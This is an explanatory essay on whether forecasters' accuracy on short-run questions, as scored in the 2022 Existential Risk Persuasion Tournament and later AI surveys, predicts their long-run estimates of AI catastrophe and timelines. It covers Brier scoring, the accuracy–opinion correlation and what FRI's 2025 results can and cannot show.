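# Whether accuracy on short-run AI questions predicts forecasters' long-run views on AI risk

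## Background: the forecasters, the scores and the disagreement about AI

Judgmental forecasting means putting a probability on a future event and later checking it against what happened. The best-known work concerns elections, wars and economic figures, whose outcomes are known within months or a few years. In 2022 researchers applied it to much more distant questions, including whether artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity by 2100. Some forecasters put that chance at a fraction of one percent and others above ten percent, and no outcome will settle the disagreement soon.

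Short-run accuracy, which researchers can measure today, is how close a person's probabilities came to the outcomes on questions that resolved within about three years. A long-run view is an estimate that nobody can score yet, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 or the date of transformative AI. If people with good short-run accuracy tended to share a particular long-run view, that would look like a reason to take the view more seriously. Researchers have checked more than once whether they do.

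### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot show whether a 10% forecast was right, because unlikely events sometimes happen, so researchers measure how far the forecast was from the outcome, most often with the Brier score. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two people forecast whether a bill will pass by December, one at 10% and the other at 25%, and the bill passes. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. The second did better, although both thought the bill would probably fail. Had it failed, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.0625. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

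Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A person who believes the chance is q but announces p expects an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what they announce, and it is zero when p equals q. The second term varies from question to question, so even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on fair coin tosses and about 0.02 on events with a 2% chance.

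Raw scores therefore mislead when people answer different questions, because someone who sticks to near-certainties will look highly skilled. The usual remedy is to standardise each score by subtracting the average score of everyone who answered that question, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those scores spread. For example, a forecaster might score 0.20 on a hard question, where the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.10, and 0.02 on an easy one, where the average and standard deviation are both 0.01. The forecaster's raw score is better on the easy question, but after standardising, the forecaster is half a standard deviation better than average on the hard question and a full standard deviation worse than average on the easy one.

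### Superforecasters

Superforecasters have the best-documented short-run records. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team around the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the early 2010s, the team entered a forecasting tournament set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The questions ranged from events in the East China Sea to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the prize went to whoever moved their probability estimates fastest towards 0 for events that did not happen and towards 1 for events that did, without incurring the steep penalties for confident mistakes.

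Good Judgment won. Its best methods for pooling forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts, and they beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%. These figures are for pooled forecasts, not individuals. But the project also kept individual records, and after the first year it put the top 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. The project found that probability training and teamwork each improved accuracy, so some of the superforecasters' later success probably came from working with other strong forecasters.

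The forecasters were selected for their measured accuracy, mostly on short-run geopolitical and economic questions. The selection did not test their accuracy on AI in particular, or on anything decades away.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and domain experts answered the same long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock and several colleagues study forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Accounts differ on the split, but there were evidently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also reports answers from 88 superforecasters on the AI-risk questions.

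The tournament defined "expert" broadly. Its call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Those who joined included specialists in AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, and some who worked on existential risk in general. Readers commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), cited figures from the full results showing that about 42% of the experts, against 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent cause. The same results showed that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may well differ from AI researchers at large, and FRI cautioned that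 they were not a representative sample.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants could update their forecasts until the last stage closed on October 31, 2022.

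The organisers planned questions about events less than three years, ten years, and thirty or more years away. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), puts the total at 172, while *The Returns to Science* counts 59, probably because FRI counts a question separately for each date it covers. Not everyone answered every question. Nearly all the superforecasters estimated AI risk, for instance, but only about a third answered the questions on when advanced AI would arrive. Standardised scores are designed for comparing forecasters who answered different questions, and FRI later compared its participants in standard deviations.

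FRI meant its payments to reward both accuracy and persuasion. The call for applicants promised between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and FRI gave prizes for written rationales that helped other people forecast better. Outcomes after 2030 would come too late to be used for payment, so for those dates FRI rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

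Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope had been that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would help the two groups converge on good estimates.

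### The estimates of AI risk

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. For extinction, participants gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". These were the median answers on AI, with the number of respondents for each.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
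| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert rows cover only the AI specialists, who make up well under half of the 80 experts. Their median for catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters' median, and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. Two other expert figures often quoted alongside these, 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, cover risk from all causes. The superforecasters' corresponding figures are 9% and 1%.

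The groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. Surprisingly, the two groups disagreed little about priorities. When FRI had participants divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

I would be a mistake to read much into the decimals.

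The same readers' discussion cites a separate FRI survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, who had either firm prior views or practice with probabilities, but nobody in the discussion could say how much smaller.

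### The estimates of timing

Part of the gap in risk forecasts could come from disagreement about when powerful AI will exist. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the two main ways FRI approached this timing.

One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. People disagree about what would count as AGI, so FRI asked participants to estimate the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would affirm that it exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered. Among experts of every kind, of whom 12 to 15 answered, the medians were 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

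The other question was about a date. Participants estimated when developers would first have a single, publicly known system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge who is trying to expose it;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

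The superforecasters' median date was 2060. The experts' median was 2046, both for all the experts and for the nine AI specialists who answered. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI specialists' dates grew by 35%. In a group of nine, one or two people changing their answers could cause that much growth.

A survey after the tournament showed how much the forecasts depended on the definition of AGI. FRI now described AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and the superforecasters' median chance of it by 2070 was 13%. That was lower than the 20.5% they gave for Bostrom's verdict by 2050, even though the new deadline was 20 years later. They also gave a 3.8% chance that, by 2070, world output would jump in one year to more than 115% of its previous peak, but only a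 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

Most of the disagreement about AI risk seems to be about what happens once AGI exists, rather than when it arrives. Among those who responded in the same survey, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. Told to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters gave a median of 1% and experts 6%, which is still six times as high.

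All of these estimates date from 2022 or the months just after. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some participants have presumably changed their views since.

### Decades without a score

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, including questions on AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The next batch resolves in 2030. The institute's staff hope eventually to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, but most of the forecasters will die before their estimates for 2100 can be checked.

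Even then, one outcome would only weakly separate the two groups' scores. If the century passes without an AI catastrophe, a forecast of 12% gets a Brier score of 0.0144 and a forecast of 2.13% gets 0.0005. That gap is about a quarter of the gap between the two forecasters' scores on the failed bill. If a catastrophe does happen, the forecasts may never be scored.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Anyone who has to decide now between 2% and 12% needs another reason to trust one group over the other, and people usually look first at forecasting records that have already been scored.

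## Three questions that are easily confused

A person who turns to forecasting records to choose between 2% and 12% may have any of three questions in mind:

- Do accurate people hold different long-run views from inaccurate people? Researchers measure this with the accuracy–opinion correlation, the correlation between people's short-run accuracy and the level of their long-run estimates.
- Will the people who are accurate now also be accurate later? This depends on skill transfer, the degree to which people who do better on one kind of question or time horizon also do better on another.
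- How much more weight should accurate people's long-run views get?

Researchers can already test whether more accurate forecasters hold different views on AI risk, because that takes only accuracy scores and opinions. To measure how well short-run skill carries over to questions about 2100, they would also need scores for forecasts about 2100, which don't exist yet. The weight that accurate forecasters' long-run views deserve depends on how much skill carries over, so researchers can't measure that yet either.

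The Forecasting Research Institute distinguishes these questions when it looks ahead to 2030. It wants to know how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and, separately, whether people who are accurate over those longer periods hold different views on existential risk. But it concludes from near-zero correlations in its existing data that short-run accuracy gives "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible". That seems right for choosing between a camp with low estimates and a camp with high ones, since neither is clearly more accurate. The conclusion does not follow for individuals, because an accurate person's estimate could be much closer to the truth than an inaccurate person's without the correlation showing it.

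### Skill that leaves no correlation

Suppose someone who had all of today's evidence and made no mistakes would estimate some long-run risk at 3%. Call this the best available estimate. Four people with good short-run records and four with poor ones estimate the same risk. The last row of the table changes the example by adding four percentage points to the estimate of each person with a poor record.

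| Group | Estimates (%) | Average (%) | Average distance from 3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate | 0, 1, 5, 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Inaccurate, moved up | 4, 5, 9, 10 | 7 | 4 |

Before the move, both groups' estimates average 3%, so accuracy has exactly zero correlation with how high someone's estimate is. Yet skill has transferred fully, because the people who did better on short-run questions are also five times closer to the best estimate of the long-run risk.

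A group's average squared error equals the squared distance between its average estimate and the right answer, plus the variance of its members' estimates. That is 0 + 0.5 for the accurate group and 0 + 6.5 for the inaccurate group. The correlation picks up differences between the groups' averages, but these groups differ only in variance.

After the move, the inaccurate group averages 7% and a correlation appears, about −0.73 if each person is counted simply as accurate or inaccurate. The accurate people have not changed their estimates or become more skilled, but the inaccurate people's errors, which previously cancelled out, now lean in one direction.

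Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model around this distinction. Bias in their model is error in a consistent direction, and noise is random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Bias moves the average of a group's judgements without changing their spread, and noise widens the spread without moving the average. (The model measures both on a scale with no upper or lower limit. With probabilities close to 0%, errors have more room to go up than down, so noise alone can raise a group's average. Medians and rank correlations suffer much less from this.)

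The third component is information, which the paper illustrates with two tosses of a fair coin. Someone who has seen neither toss should put the chance of two heads at 25%, but someone who has seen the first coin land tails should put it at 0%. People who look for a correlation between accuracy and opinion presumably hope that accurate forecasters have likewise noticed something about AI that the others have missed.

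For superforecasters, though, information mattered least. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's data and compared superforecasters with untrained people who worked alone. Lower noise accounted for an improvement equal to 23.5% of the untrained group's Brier score, lower bias for 15.0% and more information for 8.1%. If the same skills carried over to long-run questions, much of the benefit would be a narrower spread of forecasts, as it is among the eight forecasters before the move. It is far from certain that they would, because the analysis covered only questions that were open for at most 180 days, and these figures come from forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. The figures also partly reflect the superforecasters' teamwork.

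Untrained people tended to overestimate the probability of any change from the status quo, while superforecasters showed little bias either way. An AI catastrophe would be a very large change, so if this bias carried over, less accurate people would give higher estimates of AI risk, and accuracy would correlate negatively with those estimates. A correlation near zero is therefore some evidence against the bias carrying over, but it doesn't show whether accurate people's estimates of AI risk are less noisy.

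When the correlation is near zero, the natural next test is to compare the spread of long-run estimates at different levels of accuracy. Researchers should measure that spread in ratios or log odds, not percentage points. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of ten, as do estimates of 2% and 20%, but the first pair is 0.9 points apart and the second is 18. Measured in points, a group with low estimates would seem to agree closely just because its numbers are small. FRI's published chart can't replace this test because it shows only the median for each quarter of participants, ranked by accuracy, and a confidence interval for that median, whose width depends on the number of people as well as on how much they disagree.

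A narrower spread of views among accurate forecasters would be a sign of transfer, but not proof. People can also agree because they read the same sources or talk to each other, and the XPT's superforecasters spent part of the tournament in groups of their own.

### A correlation without skill

If the best available estimate were 7% instead of 3%, the eight estimates after the move would be the same, and the correlation would still be −0.73. But the accurate group would be off by four points on average, and the inaccurate group by only 2.5. A researcher who saw only the scores and the estimates could not tell whether the best available estimate was 3% or 7%.

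A correlation like this could easily arise without any forecasting skill. Suppose Anna and Ben are forecasting which of many AI milestones developers will reach within a year, and neither knows which are easier. Anna expects AI to move fast and gives every milestone a 70% chance. Ben expects it to move slowly and gives every milestone 30%. If developers reach 70% of the milestones, Anna's average Brier score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.37. If they reach only 30%, the scores are swapped.

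Suppose Anna also thinks that fast progress is dangerous, and so gives a higher chance of catastrophe than Ben. In a large group of people like Anna and Ben, researchers would find that the more accurate forecasters were the more worried ones if the year was fast, and the less worried ones if it was slow. Anna may deserve some credit for expecting a fast year, but her good score on a hundred milestones comes from a single judgement about the speed of AI, and one year is only one test of it.

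Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that accurately predicting an extreme event, such as a product becoming a huge hit, can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will correctly predict more of these rare events than a careful forecaster, but will also be wrong more often. They derived this result from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. The warning applies more to track records that rest on a few correct extreme predictions than to scores averaged over many ordinary questions.

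Forecasts about AI seem to reflect a general expectation about how fast it will progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the following year's AI developments. The survey also asked when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on AI benchmarks than people who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid benchmark gains and still think HLMI is decades away if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it.

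Some individual results are consistent with a tendency to expect fast AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three members of its staff did especially well on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark where scores rose faster than the typical participant expected. Their worst results were on benchmarks of software engineering and machine-learning research, where they expected more progress than occurred. This tendency cannot explain all their results, however, because all three finished in the top 41 of 413 and also did well on a question about public concern over AI, which grew more slowly than the typical participant expected.

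The way accuracy is measured can also create a correlation between accuracy and long-run views. Some surveys score people on intersubjective accuracy, which is how well they predict other participants' answers. Someone with an unusual opinion who assumes that others share it will score badly, even if the opinion is correct. In the XPT, superforecasters in the top fifth for intersubjective accuracy put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

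*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of computer systems with minds, used a similar measure based on only two questions. It found that accuracy was largely independent of people's other answers, and no correlation was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The more accurate participants consistently leaned towards faster growth in the number of digital minds, which the paper suggests may reflect a real link with forecasting skill. Even if the link is real, it could come from a shared expectation about speed. The paper also cautions that how well people predict others' answers may reveal little about how accurate their own views are.

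To separate skill from a lucky expectation, researchers need scores from several periods, including at least one when AI progress was slower than most people expected. Anna would lose her advantage over Ben in such a period, while someone who could tell the easy milestones from the hard ones would keep an advantage in both fast and slow periods. Within a single period, a mix of questions where events moved faster and slower than expected also helps.

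### The argument from track record

People who cite a forecasting record in support of a long-run view are relying on something like this argument:

1. People who have been more accurate so far owe it at least partly to a lasting skill.
2. That skill applies to questions about AI.
3. It also applies at long horizons, to outcomes decades away.
4. Accurate people share a long-run view that differs from the view of less accurate people.
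5. Therefore, that view deserves more weight.

Researchers can check for a lasting skill by scoring the same people again on new questions, even though nobody observes the true probability of an event. The statistician Aldous shows that when two people answer the same questions, the part of the Brier score that comes from chance cancels, so over many questions the difference between their scores indicates whose probabilities were closer to the true ones. The best evidence on whether such differences last comes from people who have forecast for several years, mostly on geopolitics.

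To test whether forecasting skill applies to AI, researchers need to take people with established records on other subjects and score them on AI questions. The XPT provides some of this evidence, since superforecasters answered questions about AI benchmarks that have since resolved. If people with strong geopolitical records did no better on those questions than people without them, that would be evidence against the skill applying to AI, even if they were clearly skilled at geopolitics.

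Nobody has evidence on horizons of several decades. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who were accurate over two years are also accurate over eight. If they are, it will be somewhat easier to believe that their accuracy extends to 2050 or 2100, though this will not have been tested directly. Forecasting benchmark scores or research spending over eight years may require quite different judgements from estimating how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity.

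The correlation between accuracy and opinion can test only the claim that accurate people share a distinct view. FRI's near-zero correlations count against this claim but do not bear on the other premises. They are not evidence that forecasting skill fails to carry over to AI risk, and a strong correlation would not have proved that it does.

The AI Futures Project gives a short version of the argument but calls the inference naive. The typical participant in the AI Digest survey was about right on benchmark scores and expected HLMI in 2030, so HLMI might be on track for 2030. Because the questions were about AI, the argument does not assume that skill transfers from another subject. But it relies on a single year of results and extrapolates from benchmark scores to machines that outperform people at everything. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 also scored about as well as those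 who expected it sooner, so the more accurate participants did not share a distinct view of when it would arrive.

Giving accurate forecasters extra weight may change very little, even if every premise about skill is true. Before the move, the average estimate is 3% both for all eight forecasters and for the accurate ones alone. The extra weight would then matter only to someone who could consult one or two forecasters and wanted to know whom to ask. After the move, the average for all eight is 5%, while the average for the accurate ones is still 3%. Whether ignoring the inaccurate forecasters is then better depends on whether skill transfers. If the best available estimate is 3%, ignoring them removes an error of two points, but if it is 7%, ignoring them doubles the error from two points to four.

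## What the 2022 tournament found when its first questions resolved

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the XPT's participants on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Most of these forecasts looked two or three years ahead. FRI compared groups of participants with each other, with members of the public and with simple mechanical rules. It found no sign that more accurate participants gave different estimates of long-run risk than less accurate ones.

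### Two groups with nearly the same accuracy

The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, including benchmark scores. FRI compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field, so an AI specialist would count as an expert on AI benchmarks but not on the price of hydrogen.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that these two groups were almost equally accurate. Among all the groups of participants it compared, the best was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the worst, and the differences were not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the best group would be more accurate than a randomly chosen member of the worst group about 55% of the time.

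Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. That gap is ten times the largest gap between groups inside the tournament, so those groups' similar scores can't be explained by the questions being too easy or too random to reveal differences in accuracy.

The gap between XPT participants and the public is harder to interpret. Some of the participants' lead presumably came from their months of work and debate, and a person's effort on one set of questions may not carry over to the next.

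The result gives some support to the claim that forecasting skill carries over to new subjects. The superforecasters' records were mostly in geopolitics, yet they did about as well as specialists on the specialists' own subjects. But this result combines all the subjects, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI outcomes for which FRI published separate figures.

### Simple rules and medians

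Individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. FRI attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

In most short periods, the no-change rule outscores even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities of unlikely events. With ten independent questions, each about an event that has a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 2% every time has a slightly better expected Brier score than the rule, which assigns 0%. But the forecaster scores better only if at least one of the events happens, and there is an 82% chance that none does. Losing to the rule over three years without such an event is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement about rare events.

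Because humanity has not gone extinct so far, the no-change rule also puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0%. The rule did well between 2022 and 2025 because most things don't change much in three years. That has almost no bearing on whether AI will kill a large part of humanity by the end of the century, so the rule's short-run record doesn't make the 0% figure more credible. A person who gives low probabilities to every dramatic event could build a good short-run record in the same way.

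Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group. FRI found that the median of participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, a gain more than five times the largest gap between groups. On a bell curve, that would put the median ahead of about 84% of participants. FRI found weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat trend extrapolation.

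Medians help because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On AI and climate technology, most participants erred in the same direction, which a median cannot correct.

### The forecasts about AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress. FRI published the probabilities that the groups gave in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, to four outcomes that later occurred. Three were scores that language models reached on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

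| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but still did poorly. They gave every outcome less than a 50% chance, and the Olympiad result less than a 1 in 11 chance. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' figures have an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' figures 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

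How much credit the experts deserve depends on how many separate surprises the table contains. The four outcomes clearly weren't independent, because better language models raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension at the same time. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' probabilities do (the product of the four unrounded ratios). If the four amount to a single surprise about the speed of AI progress, the factor is between two and four, which is a real advantage, but one lucky guess could produce it.

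A further problem is that the Olympiad question could resolve early only if an AI won gold early, because participants were forecasting the year of the win. If none had won by mid-2025, the question would still be open. Early results therefore include more of the milestones that AI reached quickly, which makes people who expected fast progress look more accurate. One such question can't have changed the scores on all 38 very much, but it is a quarter of the questions in the table above.

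The superforecasters also had low expectations for AI spending and research. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts with estimates that Epoch AI used in a model of AI timelines. The superforecasters' median for spending on the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million.

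They were further apart on growth. Epoch expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, the superforecasters by 6% to 11% and the experts by 6% to 20%. For algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from less computing power, the superforecasters' range works out at an improvement of 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, the experts' at 1.4 to 1.7 and Epoch's at 1.6 to 4.5. Epoch's figures are estimates, not outcomes, so they can't be used to score the forecasts. But the comparison suggests that the low benchmark forecasts came from a general expectation of slow progress. The experts were also much closer to the superforecasters than to Epoch on growth in spending and algorithms, even though their benchmark forecasts were better than the superforecasters'.

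### Why the experts' lead on AI did not carry through

Both groups, by contrast, were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

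In both fields, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which did not.

That leaves two explanations for the experts' better AI forecasts. They may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations proved correct. The second explanation has some support, because the AI and climate specialists were presumably mostly different people, and both groups were more optimistic than the superforecasters. Six outcomes are far too few to decide between the explanations, and both could be partly right.

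Experts and superforecasters could be equally accurate overall and still differ substantially on AI, because only four of the 38 questions were about AI. Suppose the experts beat the superforecasters by half a standard deviation on each of those four, and every question counts equally. This would raise the experts' overall average by only 0.05 standard deviations, and a deficit of 0.06 on each of the other 34 questions would cancel it.

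### Accuracy and estimates of risk

To test whether more accurate participants held different long-run views, FRI ranked them all by their accuracy on the resolved questions and divided them into quarters. It then compared the quarters' median estimates of various risks by 2100 and calculated the correlation between accuracy and participants' estimates of each risk. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant, and accuracy was not consistently associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

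A correlation measures a steady rise or fall, so it could be zero if the most and least accurate people both gave high estimates while those in the middle gave low ones. Comparing the quarters could reveal such a pattern, but only a strong one, because with 169 participants no quarter can have had many more than 42 people.

FRI showed the uncertainty in each median with a 95% bootstrap interval. A bootstrap estimates how much a quarter's median might have varied with different people in it, by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the same size from the quarter, allowing repeats, and recalculating the median. FRI's summary of the study does not give the correlation coefficients or the number of people behind each one, and both affect how strong a relationship the result can rule out.

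Part of this result follows from the groups' equal accuracy. Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about AI risk, so if one group had been much more accurate, its members would have made up most of the top quarter and pulled that quarter's median towards their view. But if two groups of equal size differed in accuracy by the full 0.18 standard deviations, the better group would make up about 56% of the top quarter and 44% of the bottom one. Because the two quarters would contain similar shares of each group, their medians would be similar however far apart the groups were on risk.

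A noticeable correlation would therefore have had to come mostly from differences within the groups, for instance if the most accurate superforecasters were more worried about AI than other superforecasters. FRI's result is evidence against a strong pattern of that kind across the whole tournament. It is weaker evidence about each group alone, because a positive correlation among experts and a negative one among superforecasters would tend to cancel out when FRI pooled the groups.

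The resolved questions may also have produced too little disagreement between the opposing camps to test their long-run views. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. People who give similar short-run answers get similar scores, so accuracy cannot show which of them has the better long-run view. The AI benchmarks are a partial exception, because the experts' probabilities there were two to four times the superforecasters'. The gap was wider for AI extinction by 2100, where the experts' median was about eight times as high.

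People with better intersubjective accuracy had tended to be less worried, but FRI did not find this tendency when it scored people against events. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier result covered only superforecasters and extinction from any cause, but it is a reason not to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

### Accuracy on AI questions alone

The accuracy scores in this analysis combine all the resolved subjects, so a participant could reach the top quarter by doing well on nuclear weapons, hydrogen and carbon capture while being badly wrong about AI. In the summary, FRI reports no separate correlation between accuracy on AI questions and estimates of AI risk. Its near-zero result for the combined scores therefore does not show that good and bad forecasters of AI held the same views on AI risk.

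A relationship between accuracy on the AI questions and estimates of AI risk could easily disappear in the combined score. Suppose a quarter of the questions were about AI, and people with higher estimates of AI risk tended to be more accurate on them. An opposite tendency a third as strong on the other questions would cancel this out.

There is some reason to suspect this happened. The more worried group was more accurate on the four published AI outcomes. But on questions about rare disasters, anyone who overestimated the danger lost accuracy when nothing happened, and people who worry about AI may also worry more than average about nuclear and biological weapons. FRI's group averages aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't show whether the individual experts who forecast AI best were also the more worried ones. FRI could probably check by scoring each subject separately, using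 data it already has.

FRI also reports no correlation between accuracy and views on when advanced AI will arrive. Accuracy could be more strongly related to these views than to views on risk, because someone who expected AGI soon had an obvious reason to forecast high benchmark scores in 2022. The tournament would be only a small test of this, because perhaps 45 people answered the AGI questions.

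More AI questions resolve in 2030, and some of them are closer to what the two camps disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look at labour-force participation in rich countries, US spending on computer research and development, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. A person could have been right about MATH and MMLU and still be wrong about whether AI changes how many people work. Some questions won't show which camp forecasts better. Superforecasters and experts both predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so both groups will do about equally well whatever the number is.

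## Later tests on AI questions alone: the AI Digest survey and the LEAP panel

Two projects begun after the XPT cover only AI, so forecasters can't make up for bad AI forecasts with good ones about hydrogen or nuclear weapons. The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 has already produced a comparison between people who expect advanced AI soon and those who expect it later. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is larger and will run for years, but most of its questions have not yet resolved.

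### Who answered the AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project. The project's staff co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and that they kept responses from 421 people after filtering. They promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. All the questions were optional.

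The people who chose to take part were not typical of AI researchers or of forecasters. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years of it or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. (The survey asked about machines that do "every cognitive task" better and more cheaply than human workers, so its HLMI doesn't require robots. Epoch AI's paraphrase drops the word "cognitive".)

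Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI's long-run impact on humanity would be extremely negative. The question had no deadline and covered outcomes in which nobody dies, so this figure isn't directly comparable to the XPT's 2% and 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Still, most respondents were worried about AI and had short timelines, so any comparison among them is largely between people with similar views.

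### What they expected and what happened

The survey asked about five benchmarks, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would tell Gallup that computers or advancing technology were the country's most important problem.

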